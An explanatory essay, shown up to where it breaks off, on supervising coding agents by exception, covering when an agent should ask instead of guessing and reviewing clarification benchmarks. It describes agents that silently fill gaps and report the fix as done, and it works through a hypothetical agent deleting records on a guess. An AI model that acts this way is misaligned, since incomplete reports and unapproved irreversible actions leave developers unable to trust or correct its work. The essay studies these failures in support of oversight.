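# Management by exception and whether coding agents flag what they do not know

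## Management by exception, and coding agents as the subordinates

Management by exception is a style of supervision in which the supervisor leaves routine work alone and steps in only when a subordinate or an alarm reports a problem. Factory managers, army logisticians, accountants and project managers have practised it, mostly because a manager cannot closely follow all the work. Software developers increasingly supervise AI in the same way. A developer gives a task to a coding agent, which is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a software task over many steps. The developer then does something else until the agent finishes or asks for help. This saves a lot of time if the agent notices when information is missing, asks for it, stops when it cannot go on and reports accurately what it did. If the agent fails at any of these, the developer may not learn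 of the problem until the software breaks.

### From Taylor's desk to project tolerances

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, best known for timing factory work, set out the "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1903). He describes a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", who initials every one and believes this keeps him in touch with the business. Under the exception principle, the manager receives only condensed reports that compare current figures with past averages or set standards. An assistant goes through these first and marks the exceptions, both especially good and especially bad. The manager can then see in a few minutes how things stand, and has the rest of the day for policy and for judging the people in important posts.

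This scheme requires little of the workman, since the assistant decides what counts as an exception. Taylor also did not expect workmen to supply accurate information out of goodwill. Each man wrote his working time on the same card as the details the planning office needed, and the office refused to enter his pay until the card was complete and correct. Taylor thought this was the only way to get prompt and accurate returns.

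Lester Bittel's *Management by Exception* (1964) defined the practice more narrowly than Taylor had. In Bittel's definition the manager is "spared the task of reviewing performance where things are going well", which excludes the especially good exceptions that Taylor included. Peter Brownell's *The Motivational Impact of Management-by-Exception in a Budgetary Context* (1982) quotes that definition and adds some evidence that companies had narrowed the practice too. Brownell surveyed middle managers at two electronics companies and a steel company and got 122 usable replies. By the managers' own rating, unfavourable departures from budget drew more attention than favourable ones roughly 81% of the time. Senior management picked the respondents, so the figure is only indicative.

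Project managers gave the exception a nearly numerical definition. Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, a British government reference, defines a tolerance as the agreed deviation above and below a plan's baseline that needs no escalation to the next level of management. A tolerance can apply to schedule, cost, quality, scope, benefit or risk. In PRINCE2, a widely used project-management method, the business case records the tolerance for benefits, according to AXELOS's *PRINCE2 Glossary* (2017). Project Management Basics' training guide *PRINCE2 2009* defines an exception as a situation in which someone can forecast a deviation beyond the tolerance. Escalation therefore depends on the forecast. If a board approves £100,000 with a tolerance of 10%, a project manager who has spent £60,000 and expects a final cost of £104,000 does not need to escalate. One who has spent the same amount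 but expects a final cost of £115,000 must report it immediately, while most of the overspend can still be avoided.

The report has a standard form. In Oxford Brookes University's *Exception report* template, the project manager sets out the evidence, the impact, the options and a recommendation, so that the board can decide without redoing the project manager's work. Tolerances also keep minor issues away from the board. According to Project Management Basics, a project manager who escalates every minor deviation is merely monitoring the work and not trying to correct it.

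### Looking for problems and waiting for them

In *From Transactional to Transformational Leadership*, the psychologist Bernard Bass divided management by exception into active and passive forms. An active manager "watches and searches for deviations from rules and standards" and corrects them. A passive manager intervenes only if the work fails to meet the standards. Bass compared the passive manager to someone who stands behind the last car of a moving freight train and says, "Now I know where we are going." *The cognitive-behavioral system of leadership* (2015) describes a passive leader who does not act until problems get out of hand. It counts even the active form as reactive, since the leader still responds to errors after they appear.

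Bass called leadership that relies on the passive form a prescription for mediocrity, and reported that employees say they exert little effort for such managers. The evidence is weaker than that verdict suggests, because it relies on questionnaires in which employees described both their managers and their own effort. Brownell tested whether motivation was linked to a preoccupation with bad news, a related but different habit, and found a correlation of -0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Discouragement among employees has no obvious counterpart in a computer program, so this part of the debate has little bearing on coding agents.

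The difference in what active and passive supervisors can find out does carry over to coding agents. An active supervisor can discover a deviation that the subordinate missed or left out of the report, while a passive supervisor depends on news of it arriving. In *Two Decades of Research and Development in Transformational Leadership* (1999), Bass describes the passive leader as "waiting for problems to arise", which is a little broader than waiting for a subordinate to report them, since the news may come from an angry customer. Similarly, a developer who leaves an agent to work alone learns of a problem either when the agent raises it or when it turns up later in the running software.

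### What has to be in place

Management by exception first requires an agreed norm. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that writers on the subject had said very little about what an exception is, and argued that nobody can manage by exception without a definition. Lewis proposed "a significant change with an identifiable cause".

A norm also has to rest on good records. Colonel Paul Simpson's *Management by Exception* (1971) describes a US Army check on the supply of 27 types of filter for the M60 tank, 25 of which the Army's tank command managed. Simpson's staff ran those 25 through a chart of yes-or-no criteria and flagged eight as problems, four because they had no computer record and four because they appeared to be short of stock. When the staff investigated, they found that one of the missing records had moved to a new stock number and that the other three filters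 belonged to a different supply centre. Of the four apparent shortages, two disappeared on a closer look at the figures, one came from an error in the recorded stock, and a recent purchase had already covered the last. The criteria had picked out faults in the records, and the staff still had to spend time on every flag.

Someone must also notice the departure from the norm and have a reason to report it. Taylor had an assistant watch for departures and used the pay card to supply the reason. The report then needs a channel, such as an exception report that goes to a named board. Finally, the supervisor has to be free to respond. A manager who could normally answer in minutes can't do so with forty exceptions waiting, and is then as swamped as Taylor's manager was at the start.

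### The coding agent and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on software, it needs a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. Examples include Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and SWE-agent from university research.

Most harnesses run a simple loop. The harness sends the model the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model writes a reply, which can include a call to a tool, such as one that opens a file, searches for a word or runs the tests. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop can repeat hundreds of times. When the model writes a reply that contains no tool call, the harness normally stops and shows that reply to the developer.

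The conditions for management by exception depend on different parts of this arrangement. The norm consists of the task description, the existing code, the automated tests and any instructions kept with the project. The harness provides the channel through question tools and approval settings, which vary by product. The model is largely responsible for noticing a gap and asking about it instead of continuing. An agent has no wages to withhold, so the closest equivalent to Taylor's pay card is training, in which the model's developer rewards some behaviours over others.

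Automated tests do part of the work of Taylor's assistant, since they compare the result with a written standard without relying on the agent's opinion of it. But they can only check for what somebody thought to write down.

### One bug, four outcomes

Suppose an online shop gets its delivery prices from an outside service, and the checkout page crashes whenever that service is down. The developer writes, "If the delivery service doesn't respond, charge the fallback rate so the customer can still pay," but doesn't say what the rate is.

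Whether the agent should ask depends on the rest of the project. A settings file may contain a flat rate of £4.95 with the comment "use when no quote is available", or the rate may appear nowhere because the developer agreed it with a colleague over lunch. The agent can ask or not ask in either case, which gives four outcomes.

| | The agent asks for the rate | The agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
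| The settings file contains the rate | Needless question | Correct independent work |
| The rate appears nowhere in the project | Needed question | Silent guess |

The agent works correctly on its own when it searches the project, finds £4.95 and uses it, without taking any of the developer's time. If it asks instead, it interrupts the developer for a fact that one search would have found. If the rate really is missing, the developer can answer the question in a moment with a single number.

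A silent guess is an assumption that the agent makes about a gap without telling anyone. Here the agent might write £5.00, or zero, and report that it has fixed the crash, which is true but omits the guess. The tests pass with any number because they only check that the customer can complete the order. The shop then charges the wrong price during every outage until somebody looks at the accounts.

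Developers need agents to practice selective escalation, which means passing on every question that the available material cannot settle, and no others. Counting questions does not measure this skill, because an agent can avoid silent guesses by asking about everything, or avoid needless questions by never asking, without being able to tell the two versions of the project apart.

Some cases do not fit the table. The agent might use £5.00 and write in its final message that the request gave no rate and that the developer should confirm the figure. That guess is not silent, and it works well enough if the developer reads the message before releasing the change. Or the settings file might contain a flat rate meant for something else, such as returned parcels, and the agent might mistake it for the missing rate. The agent has then searched and found an answer, but it has not filled the gap the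 developer left.

The example also shows where the older theory fits coding tasks poorly. A tolerance can flag a budget overrun because the overrun departs from a norm that everyone can read. But the delivery rate is missing from the norm itself, and no tolerance will flag that, however carefully set, so the agent has to recognise that the norm is incomplete.

### Developers who describe themselves as managers

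Some developers already use the management term. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) sorts work with coding agents into six levels. At Level 0 the agent only makes suggestions. At Level 1 it acts but asks before doing anything consequential. At Level 2 the developer hands over one bounded task and stays nearby, and at Level 3 the agent pursues a measurable goal until it meets a stopping condition. At Level 4 several agents work in parallel on separate parts of a job. Osmani calls Level 5 "managed-by-exception orchestration".

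At Level 5, a manager agent starts when a new issue arrives or a timer fires. It assigns tasks to worker agents, follows their progress, checks their output and retries what fails. It escalates to a more capable agent or a person when preset conditions are met, and it returns finished changes with evidence. Osmani's example is Symphony, an OpenAI specification that gives every issue on a project board its own agent and workspace. The manager agent resembles Taylor's assistant, but it is also a language model and can miss an exception for the same reasons as the workers below it. Osmani therefore recommends separate agents for writing and reviewing code, along with separate test runners and security checks.

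The levels combine how far a single agent goes by itself with how many agents run at once, two questions that Osmani thinks people confuse. The number of agents strongly affects what kind of supervision is possible. A developer with one agent can glance at the screen and catch a mistake, which is the active form in Bass's sense. Nobody can follow the work of twenty agents at once, so supervision becomes passive unless another program monitors them.

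Osmani also wants a written contract before each run. It states the goal, the scope, what lies outside the task, the permitted tools, the stopping condition, the evidence that will prove success, the budget, and who gets involved and when. Much of this resembles a project manager's tolerances, and it makes the norm and the channel explicit. But the contract cannot ensure that anyone notices missing information, because a developer who forgets the delivery rate in the request will probably forget it in the contract too.

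*Agentic Autonomy Levels* is one engineer's scheme and does not measure how common each level is. Osmani considers the field to be centred on Level 2, well short of the agent factory, though some people may already run hundreds or thousands of agents. Even at Level 2, the developer has mostly stopped checking each step and relies on evidence the agent produces. Osmani lists long review queues and alert fatigue among the failures to expect at Level 5, and warns against letting the agent's summary replace a review at any level.

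### The path of an exception

Before any agent starts, someone has to decide which gaps are worth an interruption, since a developer who wants to hear about every doubt might as well do the work themselves. The agent then has several chances to notice or report the missing delivery rate. It can spot the gap when it first reads the request, or search the settings file, find nothing, and ask. If it fills in a number, it can recognise that the number may be wrong. If it cannot finish properly without help, it can stop. When it hands the work back, it can state plainly which part it did not settle.

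The harness then has to pass the question or admission to the developer, who has to read it and act on it, or else catch the problem unaided. Each later step can catch an exception that an earlier one missed, but correcting it then usually takes more work or money. The developer can supply the delivery rate in one line before the work starts, while correcting it after release means paying refunds.

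## When a question is worth the interruption, and what silence tells the supervisor

A question takes up some of the developer's time for certain, while a guess costs something only if it turns out to be wrong. Let c be the cost of the interruption, L the cost of a wrong guess, and p the chance that the guess is wrong. An agent that always guesses in a given situation loses p × L on average, and an agent that always asks loses c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

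p × L > c, or equivalently when p > c / L.

Suppose a question takes five minutes of the developer's time and a wrong guess takes two hours to find and repair. Then c / L is 5 / 120, and the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong, so it should ask even when it is 95% sure.

In the online shop, the comment "use when no quote is available" might leave a 1% chance that £4.95 is the wrong delivery rate. Guessing would then waste 1.2 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If the settings file had the same figure with no comment, the chance of error might be 10% and guessing would waste 12 minutes on average, so asking would save time. If the project has no figure, any number the agent makes up is almost certainly wrong.

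The harm from interruptions and wrong guesses is easy to underestimate. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on the timing of agents' questions, counts delay as well as interruption, since an agent may sit idle until the reply comes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies caps on the number of questions, increases the penalty for each question according to how much effort it takes to read and how little its answer was likely to help. A wrong guess also does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, because other code comes to depend on it.

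### Irreversible actions and unhelpful answers

The threshold falls quickly as the possible damage grows. Suppose an agent is about to delete old order records and is 99% sure that the developer meant only the test data. If the real records would take two working weeks to reconstruct, L is 4,800 minutes and guessing loses 48 minutes on average, nearly ten times as long as asking takes. The threshold is about 0.1%. If nobody could reconstruct the records, hardly any level of confidence would justify guessing. Averages are also a poor guide here, because a company that loses its order history may not survive to benefit from the time it saved by guessing on other days.

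The chance of an unhelpful answer raises the threshold. The developer may not remember the delivery rate, or may misunderstand the question. If an answer resolves the question only a fraction s of the time, and otherwise doesn't help the agent, asking is worthwhile when s × p × L > c. With s at one half, the threshold in the two-hour example doubles to about 8%.

Sometimes the agent can also do nothing. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), discussed this kind of choice using LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings. Mutlu, in a university lecture on Horvitz's analysis, describes two threshold probabilities that separate acting, asking and doing nothing. A coding agent faces this choice when it finds an unrelated bug that nobody asked it to fix. It can fix the bug if the developer almost certainly wants that, but if the developer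 probably doesn't, even asking would waste time.

### Chow's reject rule

Pattern-recognition researchers worked out when a program should guess long before coding agents existed. A program that reads handwritten postcodes can pass an illegible one to a clerk instead of guessing. Chow described the best rule for doing so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the program's best answer exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. This is the p × L > c rule, except that the program defers to a clerk instead of a developer.

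If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program does not need an exact confidence estimate, because the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. A coding agent likewise only has to judge whether a guess's chance of being right is above the threshold. In the two-hour example the threshold is about 96%, and a habitually overconfident agent will wrongly place many guesses above it.

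Chow's rule requires someone to express errors and interruptions in the same unit, which is often hard. Franc and colleagues studied two ways to avoid this. One sets a maximum error rate for the cases the program answers itself and has it answer as many as it can within that limit. The other sets a minimum share of cases the program must answer and has it make as few errors on them as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss and abstains above a cut-off. So a team that can't weigh five minutes of a developer's attention against an error can cap the number of questions instead, provided the agent asks them where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

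The same arithmetic explains why a test rewards guessing if it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On such a test c equals L, so even a wild guess scores no worse than "I don't know".

### What a particular question is worth

Chow's rule treats handing a case over as a single action with a fixed penalty. A coding agent can choose among many questions, some much more informative than others. The expected value of information, a concept decision theorists developed in the 1960s, measures how useful each question is likely to be. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language-model agents.

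Their agent first lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It works out which action has the highest expected value on those beliefs, and calls that value V(now). For each question it might ask, it then imagines the possible answers, revises its beliefs after each one, and finds the best action under the revised beliefs. Averaging the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, gives V(after). The value of the question is

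VoI = V(after) − V(now),

and the agent asks the question with the largest VoI − c, provided that is above zero.

Suppose the agent thinks the delivery rate is £4.95 with 90% probability and £5.95 with 10%, and a wrong choice wastes 120 minutes. If it acts now, it will use £4.95 and lose 12 minutes on average. Asking which rate applies would remove that loss, saving 7 minutes on average after subtracting the 5 minutes the question takes. The p × L > c rule gives the same result here because the answer would remove all uncertainty about the rate. Asking what day the developer agreed the rate would also reduce the agent's uncertainty about the project, but that question is worth nothing because no answer would change the number the agent writes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that methods that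 pick questions by how much uncertainty they remove can favour questions that have no bearing on the task.

Dong and colleagues also object to the common practice of having an agent ask whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level. If asking takes 5 minutes, an agent that is 90% sure should ask when a mistake would waste two hours (an expected loss of 12 minutes), but not when it would waste 20 minutes (an expected loss of 2 minutes). No fixed confidence level gets both cases right. They tested their method on flight-recommendation and shopping tasks, and on a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a patient was worth 10. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

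None of these tasks involved writing software, and the calculation was easier in the game than it would be in a software project because the agent chose among 100 animals or 15 diseases, and the right answer was always on its list. If a coding agent never considers that outages might have their own delivery rate, it will give the missing number no probability, and no calculation will show that it should ask.

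### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues added the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. If corrections take little effort, the agent can learn what the user wants by acting, and asking first may add nothing. Their system, REVOIR, compares asking with acting, and they tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could send corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while every other method they compared on that test needed more. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this comparison well. With GPT-5.4-mini, any setting above low reasoning effort led to very few clarifications, apparently because the model spent the extra reasoning on its answer and not on whether to ask.

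The simulated user checked each answer against a known goal, but a developer who receives a silent guess has nothing to prompt a correction. A wrong guess is therefore quick to correct only if the agent discloses it. Suppose the agent does so in its final message, and the developer needs six minutes to read the message and change the number. Even if the guess is certain to be wrong, correcting it takes only about as long as answering a question would have, and the agent can do the rest of the job without waiting. If the developer skims past the message, the time lost is again two hours or more.

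### How many agents one person can answer

A developer who runs several agents has to divide each working hour among their questions. Luis Garicano introduced an economic model of this situation in 2000. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) explain in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that teaching everyone everything is expensive and experts have limited time, so most workers learn only the routine problems and ask an expert about the rest. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, call the result management by exception and quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

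In the model, each worker meets one problem per unit of time. F(z) is the share of problems that a worker with knowledge z can solve, so the worker passes up a share 1 − F(z). Each of those takes a fraction h of the expert's time. A team of n workers therefore needs n × h × (1 − F(z)) of the expert's time, and the expert has one unit to give. The largest team the expert can support, called the span of control, is

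n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z))).

If each request takes a tenth of the expert's time and workers solve 80% of problems themselves, the expert can support 50 workers. Raising that share to 90% is a small change, but it halves the number of problems each worker passes up, so the expert can support 100.

If each agent asks two five-minute questions an hour, it takes up ten minutes of the developer's time, so one developer can supervise at most six agents. With six, the developer has no time to review finished work, and because questions arrive at uneven intervals, some agents will be waiting in a queue that rarely clears. If each agent also produces ten minutes of work to review every hour, the maximum drops to three. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that the best number of agents per developer depends on how much reliability matters compared with cost, so a developer in charge of payment code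 should probably run fewer agents than one whose agents tidy up documentation.

Needless questions reduce the number of agents one developer can answer. If each agent asks two questions an hour and one is needless, a developer who can answer six agents could answer twelve once the needless questions stop. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real blocker, meaning a gap or obstacle that only outside help can clear. For agents that find the same number of real blockers, doubling precision halves the number of questions and doubles the number of agents that one person can answer.

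### The assumption that workers know what they do not know

Garicano's model assumes that workers recognise the problems they cannot solve. In the version Ide and Talamàs use, a worker either solves a problem and produces something, or produces nothing and can ask for help, so failure is always visible. They add AI agents that work exactly as a person with the same knowledge would, and assume computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how many agents people can supervise. Under those assumptions, the span formula applies to agents unchanged. It does not cover an agent that takes a problem it cannot solve, produces something plausible and moves on.

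Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) changed the assumption in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, AI makes mistakes that look like correct work to anyone without expertise in the subject, and these mistakes can be so costly that the firm has people check everything the AI produces. Suppose checking a task takes half as long as doing it by hand, and redoing a failed one takes 80% as long. If the AI gets 10% of tasks wrong, checking and redoing together take 58% as long as doing all the work by hand. Checking accounts for 50 of those 58 percentage points, so a lower error rate would barely reduce the total. The firm still saves time, but much less than it would if people looked only at the failures.

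A worker who recognises a problem may still keep quiet about it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so large that juniors do not voice their concerns. It suggests that something similar may happen between people and AI agents. Whatever the cause of the silence, the supervisor sees a finished task and no question.

### What silence is worth

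How far a developer can rely on that silence depends mostly on recall, the share of real blockers that the agent asks about. In a made-up example, 30 out of 100 tasks have a gap that only the developer can fill. When the agent guesses instead of asking, it is wrong 80% of the time. Tasks without a gap go wrong 5% of the time for other reasons. The agent asks only when there is a gap, and tasks it asks about don't count as silent.

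At 35% recall, the agent asks about 10.5 of the 30 gaps on average, guesses at the other 19.5, and gets 15.6 of those guesses wrong. The 70 tasks without gaps add 3.5 more failures. That makes 19.1 failures among 89.5 unflagged tasks, or about 21%.

| Recall | Tasks the agent flags | Tasks it does not flag | Wrong among the unflagged | Error rate among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 27.5 | 27.5% |
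| 35% | 10.5 | 89.5 | 19.1 | about 21% |
| 90% | 27 | 73 | 5.9 | about 8% |
| 100% | 30 | 70 | 3.5 | 5% |

Silence from an agent that asks about a third of its blockers is only a little more reassuring than silence from an agent that never asks anything, even if every question it asks is sensible and needed. Even asking about every blocker would not catch the 5% of failures that had nothing to do with missing information.

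The error rate among unflagged tasks corresponds to what Franc and colleagues call selective risk, the expected loss on the cases a program answers instead of abstaining. The developer can also use it to decide how much checking is worthwhile, because the p × L > c rule applies to reviews as well as questions. If a wrong result still loses 120 minutes, the expected loss on an unflagged task is about 26 minutes at 35% recall and about 10 minutes at 90%. A 15-minute review that reliably catches errors is therefore worth doing on every unflagged task at 35% recall, but not at 90%. With the weaker agent, the developer is back to checking everything, which management by exception was supposed to avoid.

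False alarms mostly take up the supervisor's time. Suppose the agent with 90% recall also asks 27 needless questions, each about a different task that had no gap, so that its precision is 50%. The error rate among the remaining silent tasks rises only from about 8% to about 10%, but the time spent answering doubles from 135 minutes to 270. The number of agents one person can supervise therefore depends on precision, while recall determines whether that person can trust an agent's silence. Better recall also adds to the supervisor's workload because the agent asks more questions, but those questions prevent failures that would have been far worse than the interruptions.

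A developer can judge precision from experience, because they see every needless question. They may not notice the questions an agent failed to ask until something breaks, so they can mistake low recall for competence for a long time. One remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged tasks. In a sample of 20, the developer should expect to find about four wrong if recall is 35% and one or two if it is 90%. One sample of that size can't reliably distinguish the two, but repeated samples will.

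The number of gaps matters as much as the agent's skill at finding them. If only five of the 100 tasks had a gap instead of 30, an agent with 35% recall would have an error rate of about 7.5% on the tasks it didn't flag, slightly lower than the rate for the agent with 90% recall on the original set. So a developer can get much of the benefit of a better agent by filling the gaps in a request before the work starts.

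## Spotting gaps in a request before work begins

Developers can only fill the gaps they notice, and the developer in the shop example left out the delivery rate because they already knew it. The agent doesn't have the rate, so it may detect that something is missing before it writes any code. Researchers call a task underspecified when its description omits, blurs or contradicts something needed to do it correctly. Asking a question at this stage requires the least rework, but the agent also has very little information about the project and can't easily determine which gaps it could fill by searching.

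### Asking the model directly

The simplest method is to add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to ask if anything is unclear. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes with the project's code and with tests that check the fix. Human annotators had already removed the vague reports, so the researchers could treat the rest as complete.

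They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise each report so that a reader would understand the general problem but a coding agent could not solve it. The summaries kept about 18% of the original words on average. GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full report, the developers' discussion and the names of the files to change, and it replied "I don't have that information" to anything these didn't cover. The coding agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

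In the first experiment, the researchers required agents to ask questions, to test whether they could use the answers. All six models solved significantly more tasks than they did from the summary alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

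The second experiment tested whether agents noticed the gaps. Each agent received either the full report or the summary and could ask questions. Under the neutral instruction, agents were told to ask about anything unclear, and under the strongest, they were told that success depended on having every relevant detail. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent asked a question.

| Model | Summary, neutral | Full report, neutral | Summary, strong | Full report, strong |
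|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stronger wording made Llama ask questions about twice as often, but it still couldn't tell a full report from a summary. Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked more needed questions and fewer needless ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, although it solves the ordinary version of these tasks about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Still, the effect of the wording was erratic enough that writing "ask if unclear" in a project's instructions may not work.

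The third experiment examined the questions the models asked. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but they got about the same amount of information by the researchers' measure. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and Deepseek asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug would rarely know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) later used rewards to train a model to ask better questions.

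The detection test counted only questions in an agent's first three turns. An agent that searched the code for longer before asking a good question would have been scored as asking nothing, so the test may have penalised searching first, the habit that produced the best questions.

### A separate agent that looks for gaps

An agent that edits code and also watches for missing information may neglect the second job. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) gave the two jobs to different agents. The main agent searches and edits the code, while an "intent agent" reads the record of that work and looks only for missing information. On a stripped-down version of SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, the pair solved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

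*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post on the study, reports that an agent with no way to ask solved 54.8%, while one with the full reports solved 70.4%. The pair therefore made up nearly all of the loss caused by the missing text. With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the pair also solved 69.4%, compared with 61.6% for a single agent.

The pair also asked selectively. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks, about three per task. On the other 156, it solved 120 and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121, so the pair lost almost nothing by not asking. On the 344 tasks where it did ask, the figures imply that it solved about 66%, compared with 44% for the agent that couldn't ask. Edwards and Schuster also report few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Kimi K2.6 asked on 87% of tasks, with nearly nine questions each time,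 and solved no more tasks overall.

The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in its run, when it had probably already built on a guess. The pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages. Because the intent agent keeps reading as the work proceeds, it can catch gaps that aren't apparent from the request alone, but the developer pays for a second model throughout.

Screening the request once is an alternative that takes less computation. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant with a classifier trained to recognise unclear requests. If the classifier flags a request, a second trained model writes a clarifying question. Otherwise, the assistant writes the code without asking.

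### Comparing several programs

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) looks for gaps in a request by comparing programs a model writes for it, rather than by asking the model's opinion of the request. The model writes several programs, and the method runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the method treats the request as ambiguous, shows the model one program from each group that behaved alike, and has it write questions about the differences. For example, a model asked to sort a list might write some programs that sort in ascending order and others that sort in descending order. It could then ask which order the user wants.

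On 427 short Python exercises, the method flagged 140 as ambiguous and raised GPT-4's success rate from 71.0% to 80.8%. Ten people answered its questions, but they could see the tests the finished program had to pass, so they may have known more about what was wanted than an ordinary user would.

Programs can also disagree because the model made a mistake in one of them, even though the request was clear. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions, but comparing programs mixes the two. Comparing programs can also miss a gap. If every program sets the missing delivery rate to zero, the programs agree and the agent doesn't ask about it.

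### Keeping questions whose answers change the program

Comparing these methods requires a set of tasks with known gaps. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) made one from 419 programming-contest problems. Two doctoral students deleted one to three necessary details from each problem and kept the deleted text as the answer. One problem calls for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, the model must either ask one question or submit its program.

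The six models in the original test mostly responded with programs rather than questions. The problems had 1.65 gaps on average, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.29. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked even fewer with extended reasoning switched on. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than two, but many of its questions weren't about the gaps. On problems with two gaps, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. Models were good at noticing when a problem didn't specify the number of decimal places, but bad at noticing when the order of operations was unclear.

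The same group then developed a method for choosing questions, which Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *CONTRA*. It works as follows:

1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and those the request already answers. To discard one as answered, it must cite the text that answers it.
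3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. At least two of the three programs in a group must agree for their output to count. The question survives if the two groups' outputs differ on any input.
4. It asks one surviving question at a time and uses each reply to decide whether another is still needed.

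In the online shop, a program that assumes £4.95 and one that assumes £5.95 would charge different totals during an outage, so CONTRA keeps the question about the rate. This resembles the value-of-information calculation, but CONTRA doesn't estimate how likely each answer is or how much harm a mistake would do, so it can keep a question even when the alternative is unlikely and a mistake would do little harm.

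Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with the earlier methods on ClarifyCodeBench and added 80 complete problems to check for needless questions. Each method could ask up to five questions per problem. The table shows averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 19% | 42% |
| Ask or Assume | 24% | 33% |
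| ClarifyGPT | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

ClarifyGPT found more gaps than direct prompting, but five in six of its questions were off target. The separate gap-finding agent, which did well on SWE-bench Verified, was only slightly better than direct prompting here. CONTRA had the best recall and precision but still missed about 62% of the gaps. In the earlier worked example, an agent with similar recall left errors in about a fifth of the tasks it didn't flag.

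In CONTRA's first step, models came up with questions that covered most of the known gaps within about four rounds, but they also produced many irrelevant ones. After the filters in steps 2 and 3, the remaining questions covered half the gaps, and only 22% of them were on target. Choosing at most five questions to ask doubled the share that were on target but reduced coverage to 38% of the gaps.

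Fang and colleagues also compared CONTRA with two complete harnesses, Claude Code and OpenHands. All three ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, so the results don't describe Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. Claude Code asked about 6% of the gaps, OpenHands about 8% and CONTRA about 21%. OpenHands asked a needless question on about a third of the problems that had no gaps, while the other two did so on one in twenty.

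### Clients who want new software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much larger tasks, 100 of them based on real commissions from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, each worth at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some starter files, and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. It then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the result passes every acceptance test. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers questions about what the client wanted, so the researchers can tell misunderstandings from coding errors.

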